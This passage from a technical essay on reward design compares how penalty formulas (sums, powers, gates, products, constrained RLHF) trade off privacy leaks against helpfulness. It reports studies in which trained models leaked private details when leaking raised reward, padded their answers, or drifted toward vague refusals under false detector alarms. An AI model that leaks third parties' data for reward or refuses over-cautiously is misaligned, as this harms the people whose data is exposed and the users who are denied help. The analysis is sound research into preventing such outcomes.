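The penalty comes from a classifier that estimates the probability P that a set of searches reveals something private. It looks at each new batch of searches b, alone and together with the recent earlier ones. If B is the whole set including the new batch, the two costs are

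$$c_{\text{alone}} = \max\big(0,\; P(b) - 0.5\big)$$

$$c_{\text{together}} = \max\big(0,\; P(B) - \max(P(B \setminus b),\, 0.5)\big)$$

and Gurung and colleagues subtract the larger of the two from the reward for planning that batch. If a batch has a probability of 0.3 alone but raises the total from 0.6 to 0.9, it costs 0.3. A harmless batch costs nothing, even if an earlier one has already leaked. This directs the penalty at the step that caused the leak, whereas a single deduction for the whole chain would also discourage the harmless steps.

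Searches that leaked nothing could also find nearly everything the agent needed. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks so that agents could solve them without leaking. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that included a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. On questions about web documents, the agent trained with the penalty was almost as accurate as the one trained without it (66.3% against 66.8%). In the parcel case, by contrast, there may be no substitute for the address.

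Part of the reduction may be specific to the detector. StepFun-3.5-Flash, the language model that labelled the classifier's training data, also measured the final leak rates. By its measure, the penalty lowered the rate on 100 test chains from 38.3% to 7.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no role in training, measured a fall from 52.0% to 14.3%. Both reductions are large, but the final rate Claude measured was about twice as high. This would be expected if training was better at removing leaks that the detector recognises, although Claude also measured a higher rate before training.

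When a program deleted every named entity from the searches of the agent trained with the penalty, the leak rate fell further, to 1.1%, but the share of solved chains also fell, to 52.6%.

### The same penalty in two models

A penalty's effect can also depend on the model that receives it. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combined scores for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. A diagram that a program couldn't process received either zero or a negative reward.

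The negative reward had no measurable effect on Llama. It made Qwen less likely to settle on one template and produce much the same diagram for every description. This side effect on variety seems to have mattered more than the number of invalid diagrams.

In both versions, an invalid diagram gets no credit for its other qualities, so the experiment tests only the effect of adding a further deduction. This makes it weak evidence about a leak whose penalty other qualities can offset. Still, Rombach and colleagues advise matching the penalty to how often the starting model produces invalid output. That advice is consistent with group-based training, where a penalty affects only groups that contain both valid and invalid answers.

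They also found that raising the weight on one quality didn't improve that quality and sometimes led to uniformly poor diagrams, while equal weights did better. As with the tripled weights in the medical rubric, a developer can't assume that giving a quality more weight will improve it.

### Longer training

In the medical experiment, an early check would have been misleading. The researchers repeated the runs and saved the models every 50 steps. With the summed rubric, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so more than 60% of the decline came in the first sixth of training. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by the end, so nearly three quarters of the decline came after step 50. A developer who checked only at step 50 would have thought that regrouping had prevented most of the damage.

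The researchers attribute the later decline to the fact that ProRubric still adds scores across groups of criteria. It prevents strengths from offsetting flaws within a group, but extra material can still raise the total. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric grew to 9,800 characters, more than three times the length of the untrained model's.

New flaws also kept appearing in the counselling experiment. Of the 20 habits that Dynalize listed in 200 steps, nine were added after step 100, six of them after step 150, although most of the latest ones were uncommon and disappeared quickly. Even with the updated list, quality at step 200 was slightly below its best level in both tasks. Some of that gap is expected, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true quality.

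None of these experiments tests the hardest version of the parcel case, in which the model can get the gain only by leaking. Lan and colleagues kept required and restricted information separate, and Gurung and colleagues built tasks that an agent could solve without leaking. A direct test would use prompts where the answer is helpful because it includes the private fact, and train copies of one model with penalties just below and just above the gain from leaking. If the theory is right, the leak rate should rise during training when the penalty is smaller than the gain and fall when it is larger, and the gap between the two groups should widen as training continues.

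## Scoring rules that limit what other gains can offset

A weighted sum deducts the same amount for a leak however good the rest of the answer is, so a large enough gain in other qualities can offset it. Other scoring rules penalize small leaks more heavily, withhold credit for helpfulness when an answer contains a leak, or raise the penalty during training until leaks are rare enough.

We can use the parcel case to compare these rules. Suppose the shop holds ten private facts about the other customer. Let L be the share of them that an answer discloses, so leaking only the home address gives L = 0.1, and let H be the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1. For each rule, we can then calculate how helpful a leaking answer must be to score the same as a plain answer that leaks nothing and has H = 0.5.

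### Penalties that grow faster or slower than the leak

A designer can raise L to a power k before multiplying it by the penalty weight w:

$$R = H - w\,L^k$$

With k = 1, this is the ordinary sum. The table shows how much help a leaking answer needs to tie with the plain clean one.

| Penalty | One fact leaked | Five leaked | All ten leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 0.60 | 1.00 | impossible |
| $5L^2$ | 0.55 | impossible | impossible |
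| $\sqrt{L}$ | 0.82 | impossible | impossible |

Squaring turns a leak of 0.1 into 0.01, so even with a weight of 5 the penalty for the address is only 0.05. Taking the square root of 0.1 instead gives about 0.32. A squared penalty makes sense when each fact is fairly harmless alone but many together identify someone. In the parcel case, revealing the address causes most of the harm by itself, so a squared penalty is too small.

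Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, used a squared penalty to train a small network that routes a user's question between two language models. For each sentence, the network chooses either a weaker model on a trusted machine or GPT-4o-mini, which an outside company runs. The reward is

$$R = T - w\,L^2$$

where T is 1 if an LLM judge finds the final answer at least as good as a target answer, and 0 otherwise. For the medical questions discussed below, GPT-5 wrote the target answers after seeing every personal detail. L is the share of the user's personal details that reached the outside model, and w is normally 5. This is closer to the parcel case than the earlier privacy experiments, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes needs the private detail to answer well.

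A successful answer adds one point, so a leak that turns a failed answer into a successful one raises the total score whenever the penalty, $5L^2$, is below 1, or L is below 45%. The network was first trained to keep every sentence with a personal detail on the trusted machine. At that stage, with Qwen2-7B as the local model, it exposed 3.0% of the personal details in the medical test questions. Reinforcement learning raised this to 12.0%, while the share of successful answers rose from 71.0% to 88.4%.

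Leaks were also more common where leaking brought larger gains. Local Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters succeeded on 25.5%, 40.1% and 55.0% of the medical questions on their own, and the trained networks leaked 18.2%, 15.4% and 5.1% of the details, respectively. The pattern is looser across model families, since Qwen2-7B succeeded on 60.1% on its own but still leaked more than the largest Llama.

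Hui and colleagues then varied the penalty weight with Qwen2-7B. The second column follows from the formula.

| Weight | Largest leak that a success can offset | Successful answers | Details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 71% | 89.6% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 45% | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 32% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 22% | 79.2% | 1.2% |

The medical questions contain 4.6 personal details on average. For a question with that many, the penalty for exposing two details is 0.95 points at a weight of 5, slightly less than the reward for a success, and 1.9 points at a weight of 10. At a weight of 20, the penalty for exposing one detail is 0.95 points. The leak rate falls most steeply over this range of weights, as expected if the network leaks when the gain exceeds the penalty. Success rates also fall, because the private details often help with these questions.

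Replacing the squared penalty with a linear one left the success rate almost unchanged, at 88.1%, but the share of questions in which the network exposed more than 80% of the details rose from 1.1% to 16.2%. A linear penalty totals the same for ten questions that each leak a tenth of their details as for one that leaks everything, whereas a squared penalty is ten times as large for the single full leak. This difference can't fully explain the result. If both runs used a weight of 5, as the description suggests, the linear penalty was at least as large as the squared one for every possible leak, and it subtracted more than 4 points for a leak above 80%, in return for a gain of at most 1. Neither reward made such leaks worthwhile, so something in the training process must have contributed.

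Hui and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough gain in other qualities may still offset the penalty for a flaw in their network, and they advise against using it where users need a guarantee against this.

### Penalising small leaks heavily

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, object to weighted sums for this reason. A sum gives credit for help even in an answer that violates privacy, so it encourages small leaks that bring large gains in helpfulness. They make the absence of leaks a condition for any positive reward:

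$$R_{\text{leaking}} = -\min\left(1,\; b_1 + L^{\alpha} + H^{\beta}\right), \qquad R_{\text{clean}} = H^{\beta} + b_2\,(1 - H^{\beta})$$

The main experiments use α = 0.5, β = 2 and $b_1 = 0$. The offset $b_2$ is the reward for a clean but useless answer. With $b_2 = 0.3$, the plain clean answer to the parcel question earns 0.48. An equally helpful answer that includes the address earns −0.57. No amount of help makes up for the leak, and more help lowers the reward further, to the minimum of −1 at H = 0.9.

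Cheng and colleagues trained a system in which one agent drafts a message, another criticises it and a third writes the final version. They trained the critic and the final writer on pairs of better and worse outputs, using 394 cases from PrivacyLens, and tested the system on the other 99 with ten answers per case. These are the results with $b_2 = 0.45$, as graded by a Mistral-7B judge:

| Model | Answers that leak, before and after | Cases with a leak in ten tries, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
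|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% → 6.3% | 41% → 32% | 0.71 → 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.0% → 10.5% | 64% → 61% | 0.40 → 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.0% → 9.4% | 58% → 41% | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% → 11.7% | 34% → 31% | 0.86 → 0.86 |

Leaks became rarer in all four models, but at least three in ten cases still produced a leak within ten tries. A rule that never rewards a leak during training doesn't guarantee that the trained model never leaks. When GPT-4o graded the same outputs, leaks again fell in every model, but Mistral's helpfulness dropped from 0.71 to 0.62, so the reduction in leaks may have come with a larger loss of helpfulness than the table shows.

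Cheng and colleagues compare their system with untrained models and with other prompts and agent designs, but not with a model trained on a weighted sum. Their tests of the formula's settings are therefore the best evidence on the rule itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, $b_2$ mattered a great deal, and the way they built the training pairs suggests why. They counted an output as good if its reward was at least 0.5 and as bad otherwise, then paired every good output with every bad one. The judge rates helpfulness on four levels, equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If training used those levels, $b_2$ determined which clean final messages counted as good:

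| $b_2$ | Clean messages that count as good | Answers that leak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 9.7% | 0.71 |
| 0 | Only those with full helpfulness | 12.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | Helpfulness of 2/3 or more | 9.6% | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | Helpfulness of 1/3 or more | 6.3% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | All | 4.5% | 0.64 |

With $b_2 = 0$, training made leaks more common. The cut-off at 0.5 put clean messages that were merely good in the bad group along with the leaks. Many pairs therefore trained the final writer to be more helpful, but none trained it to prefer a merely good clean message to a leaking one, even though the formula ranks those two correctly.

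The cut-off also makes the square root matter less than the argument for it suggests, because every leaking message has a negative reward and so counts as bad whatever the exponent. The exponent can still affect the critic, whose reward is averaged over several final messages. With β = 2, raising the exponent α from 0.5 to 1 increased the leak rate from 6.3% to 8.6%, as Cheng and colleagues expected. But with β = 3, an exponent of 2, which penalizes small leaks lightly, led to fewer leaks (9.5%) than an exponent of 0.5 (12.3%). The experiments give stronger support for requiring a clean answer than for any particular penalty shape.

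### Gates

A gate in its plainest form gives every leaking answer the same bad score. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, used one to train a 3-billion-parameter model that rewrites a user's question before a remote language model sees it. The rewrite should keep what the task requires and drop other private facts. A peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for help with a Python script. The reward is

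$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the detector finds an unnecessary private fact} \\ \rho^{\alpha} \cdot \ell & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ρ is the share of essential facts that the rewrite keeps, and ℓ is a factor that falls below 1 when the rewrite is too long. The detector looks for the fact's words in the rewrite, or for text with a similar meaning.

If the parcel answers were scored this way, with H in place of ρ and no length factor, including the address would lower the score by more than any helpfulness could raise it. A subtracted penalty of more than 1 would do the same, but the two rules score leaking answers differently relative to each other. In the earlier group of four leaking answers, even a large subtracted penalty made the useful ones more likely. A gate gives all four a score of −1, so the group produces no update.

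A gate removes a harmful incentive, but it can also stop learning. A rewrite with one leak scores the same as a rewrite with ten, so the model isn't rewarded for removing nine of them. Huang and colleagues sample eight rewrites per question, and if all eight leak, the model learns nothing from that question. A gate therefore works best when the starting model already writes a fair number of rewrites without leaks.

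Huang and colleagues discuss a weak early learning signal in another part of their reward, the credit for essential facts. If a question has ten such facts and the credit is linear, each adds only 0.1. They raise ρ, the fraction of essential facts an answer includes, to a power between 0 and 1 so that the first few facts count for more. With a power of 0.5, for example, the first of ten facts would add 0.32 and the last 0.05.

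They also trained versions without each main part of the reward:

| Reward | General questions whose rewrite leaks | Essential facts kept in medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.0% | 71.0% |
| Without the privacy gate | 49.7% | 83.0% |
| Without credit for essential facts | 3.3% | 29.9% |

When the reward uses a gate alone, with no credit for essential facts, nearly empty rewrites score highest and leaks are least frequent.

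On medical questions, the rewriter trained with the full reward leaked in 4.2% of rewrites. PAPILLON, an earlier method that prompts a local model to do the rewriting, leaked in 46.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. On general questions, PAPILLON leaked less often than the trained rewriter (3.0%). With the trained rewriter and the same Llama model producing the final answer, the system answered 66.7% of medical questions correctly, compared with 60.7% for Llama alone and 79.5% for GPT-4o when it saw the full question. On general questions, 94.3% of the system's answers were at least as good as GPT-4o's, compared with 87.2% for Llama alone.

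The leak rates depend heavily on the detector, because they are measured with the same kind of text matching that triggers the gate. GPT-4o-mini, used as a separate judge, flagged at least one privacy problem in 68.4% of the trained model's rewrites. Its broader definition included combinations of harmless clues that together narrow down who someone is. It flagged these in 39.6% of rewrites, but it also flagged private details copied almost word for word in 23.0%.

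### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the rule that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. One score s measures how well an answer complies with the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another score h measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

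An answer with zero safety earns nothing, whatever its helpfulness. Above zero, help can still compensate. An answer with safety 0.8 and help 1.0 earns 0.8, which beats a fully safe answer with help 0.7. To tie with a clean answer of helpfulness h, a flawed one needs $h/s$. At s = 0.8, that means 25% more help:

| Help in the clean answer | Help the flawed answer needs at s = 0.8 | Break-even gain |
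|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | more than 1 | none |

A product of scores therefore deters a moderate flaw least when the clean alternative is poor, as in the parcel case. The outcome there depends on the safety score given for leaking the address. At 0.8, a more useful answer can easily make up for the leak. At 0, the product works like a gate and shares its drawback, because all severe violations score zero, the same as a clean but useless answer.

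Yuan and colleagues reduce the incentive to refuse by counting indirect help. An answer can score highly on h if it explains why it withholds something and offers a safe alternative. In the parcel case, offering to have the courier collect the parcel could earn much of the credit that giving the address would have earned. This raises the best score available to an answer without the flaw, and that score matters as much as the size of the penalty.

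"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" compares two models in the style of OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained mainly to refuse unsafe requests and one trained with safe-completions. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. The second model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the first model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain arises because the scale gives an outright refusal the lowest mark.

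People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts. They judged 90% of the second model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the second model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs, and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The second model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over the older o3, but those two models also differ in many other ways.

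In a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A graded safety score may contribute to this difference because, unlike a plain gate, it gives a mild violation more reward than a severe one. The experiments can't confirm this, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and no run changed only the formula from a product to a sum.

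### When more help lowers the score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, start from the properties that a score should have and derive its form. They measure safety S and helpfulness H from −1 to 1, where a positive S means the answer is safe. They require the following:

- Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
- More help raises the score of a safe answer and lowers the score of an unsafe one.
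- At some fixed level of safety, differences in the score equal differences in help, and at some fixed level of help, they equal differences in safety.

They also assume that the effect of help on the score depends only on safety, so $\partial R/\partial H = F(S)$. Integrating over H gives

$$R = F(S)\,H + G(S)$$

for some function G. At the fixed level of help, $C_2$, the score must change point for point with safety, so $F(S)\,C_2 + G(S) = S + c$ for a constant c. Solving for G gives

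$$R = F(S)\,H + S - C_2\,F(S) + c$$

F must be positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The simplest choice is F(S) = S with $C_2 = -1$ and c = 0, which gives

$$R = S\,H + 2S = S\,(H + 2)$$

A completely unsafe answer scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is as helpful as possible. Among safe answers, helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. An answer with safety S = 0.5 and helpfulness H = 1 scores 1.5, more than a fully safe answer with H = −0.6, which scores 1.4. But S is multiplied by H + 2, which only ranges from 1 to 3, so an answer with S below 1/3 can never outscore a fully safe one.

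Here, the treatment of an answer that leaks the address depends on whether the judge rates S above or below zero. If the judge gives it S = 0.4, a very helpful version scores 1.2 and beats a fully safe but nearly useless answer. At S = −0.4, the same answer scores −1.2 and loses to every safe answer. When S is close to zero, a small disagreement about its sign changes the score less, but it still reverses the incentive to be helpful.

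Lowering the score for help makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, where a more useful answer does more harm. It suits the parcel case less well, because the other customer loses the same privacy whether or not the address helps anyone. When every available answer leaks, this score and *PrivAct*'s formula both rate useless leaks above useful ones, which doesn't protect the other customer.

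Zhang and colleagues used the score to search for good reasoning steps, with the model rating its own answers, and trained the model on pairs of better and worse steps. After three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's resistance to jailbreak prompts had risen from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1, and its win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary requests had risen from 26% to 39%. Teaching the model to reason in a structured way, before the score was used, had already raised these figures to 0.65 and 31%. The main ablations change the training data and the number of rounds but not the scoring formula, so they don't show how much the formula contributed.

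Scores on a test of privacy awareness fell in the later rounds. Llama's score rose from 0.42 to 0.80 after the first round, then fell to 0.74 after the third. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76 between the second and third rounds. The models' greater resistance to harmful requests evidently didn't fully carry over to handling private information.

### Raising the penalty until a limit holds

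With all the rules so far, a designer chooses the numbers before training. Constrained methods set a limit on the flaw and let training find the penalty. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues train a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmlessness. The policy should earn as much reward r as possible while its average cost c stays at or below a limit d:

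$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the form that training actually uses, in which a multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r - \lambda\,(c - d)\,\right]$$

Since d is constant, the policy at any moment trains on r − λc, an ordinary sum with a penalty weight of λ, but λ changes during training. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, the logarithm of λ changes after each step by an amount proportional to λ times the average cost, so λ rises while the average cost is above zero and falls while it is below. The policy update divides both the r and λc terms by 1 + λ, so raising λ from 1 to 9 cuts the weight on helpfulness from a half to a tenth.

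The multiplier λ is the rate at which average reward rises as the limit loosens. In the earlier example, where the gain from leaking was spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, a penalty of 0.9 led to leaks on a tenth of them. If each leak counts as 1 toward the limit, a limit of 10% therefore gives λ = 0.9. The average gain per prompt from leaking under a limit d is $d - d^2/2$, and its slope is 1 − d, which is also 0.9 at 10%. Loosening the limit from 10% to 11% would add about 0.009 points per prompt, or 0.9 points for each additional leak.

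Unlike fixed weights, this doesn't require the developer to know in advance how much leaking gains. But the finished policy still leaks wherever the address is worth more than 0.9 points. Under a limit on the average, compensation happens between answers rather than within one, so privacy in one conversation can offset a leak in another. If costs can go below zero, even a serious leak can be offset. For example, nine very safe answers with a cost of −1 each and one serious leak with a cost of 9 average zero, which satisfies a limit of zero.

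*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. By that definition, the leak in this example is a violation even though the average cost is acceptable.

Any such limit also needs a zero point that marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Comparing answers with each other determines only the differences in their costs, so the cost model also compares each answer with a fixed reference at that boundary. If the zero point is wrong, training will enforce the wrong limit.

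Published results for this family of methods often rely on the cost model itself. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that training the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca this way generally lowered the costs that a cost model assigned to its answers to adversarial prompts. Lower costs overall mean fewer or milder violations, but a few serious ones can remain.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a requirement that the limit be met with high confidence. Samples can miss rare flaws. For example, a model that leaks in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of producing no leak in 300 answers. According to the overview in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the RAD method constrains the distribution of costs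 rather than only their average, which can also limit rare, severe violations. That paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model writes and leaves its weights unchanged.

Moskovitz and colleagues' 2023 work on constrained RLHF applied constraints to the gain instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. A trial run finds the proxy score at which true quality stops improving. The final run then keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while reaching that score, so training doesn't reward going beyond it. In the parcel case, such a target for helpfulness would remove the reward for extra help once answers were helpful enough on average. It wouldn't rule out a leak that helps the policy reach the target, and finding the target requires a trusted measure of quality.

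### False alarms and minor flaws

Strict rules increase the effect of the detector's mistakes. Suppose a specific answer that leaks nothing has helpfulness 0.9 but sometimes sets off the leak detector by mistake, perhaps because it mentions the shop's own address. A vague answer has helpfulness 0.3 and never sets off the detector. The table shows the false alarm rate above which the vague answer earns more on average, assuming any alarm gives the answer the lowest safety score.

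| Rule | Specific answer, no alarm | Specific answer, false alarm | Vague answer | Vague answer earns more above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with a penalty of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | never |
| Product | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Gate at −1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.3 | 32% |
| *STAIR*'s score | 2.8 | −2.8 | 1.6 | 21% |

With the sum, the specific answer still scores higher than the vague one even if the detector flags it every time. With a gate, the policy learns to be vague if the detector wrongly flags a third of such answers. That false alarm rate would be high as an average over all answers, but a detector may well reach it on particular topics, such as questions about addresses. Refusals on those topics could then become common while the overall false alarm rate still looks low.

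If a constraint limits flagged answers to 5% but the detector flags 10% of clean answers, the policy can't meet the limit just by eliminating real leaks. The multiplier keeps rising until the policy also avoids enough of the harmless answers that set off the detector. If the policy can't avoid them, the multiplier never settles.

False alarms add up when designers gate many flaws at once. If twenty checks each independently flag 5% of clean answers, only 36% of clean answers pass all of them. If each alarm instead deducted 0.02 from a summed score, the average clean answer would lose only 0.02. ProRubric's all-or-nothing groups limit this problem because a false alarm removes only its own group's points.

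A sum is usually the better choice for clumsy sentences, missing headings or an overlong introduction, even with a perfect detector, because good content should be able to make up for such flaws. The weights can then come from comparisons or fitted rules like those of Mu and colleagues. Revealing a stranger's home address is different because it harms someone other than the customer who benefits from the reply. That is a reason to use a gate, provided that the detector can tell a stranger's address from the shop's own.
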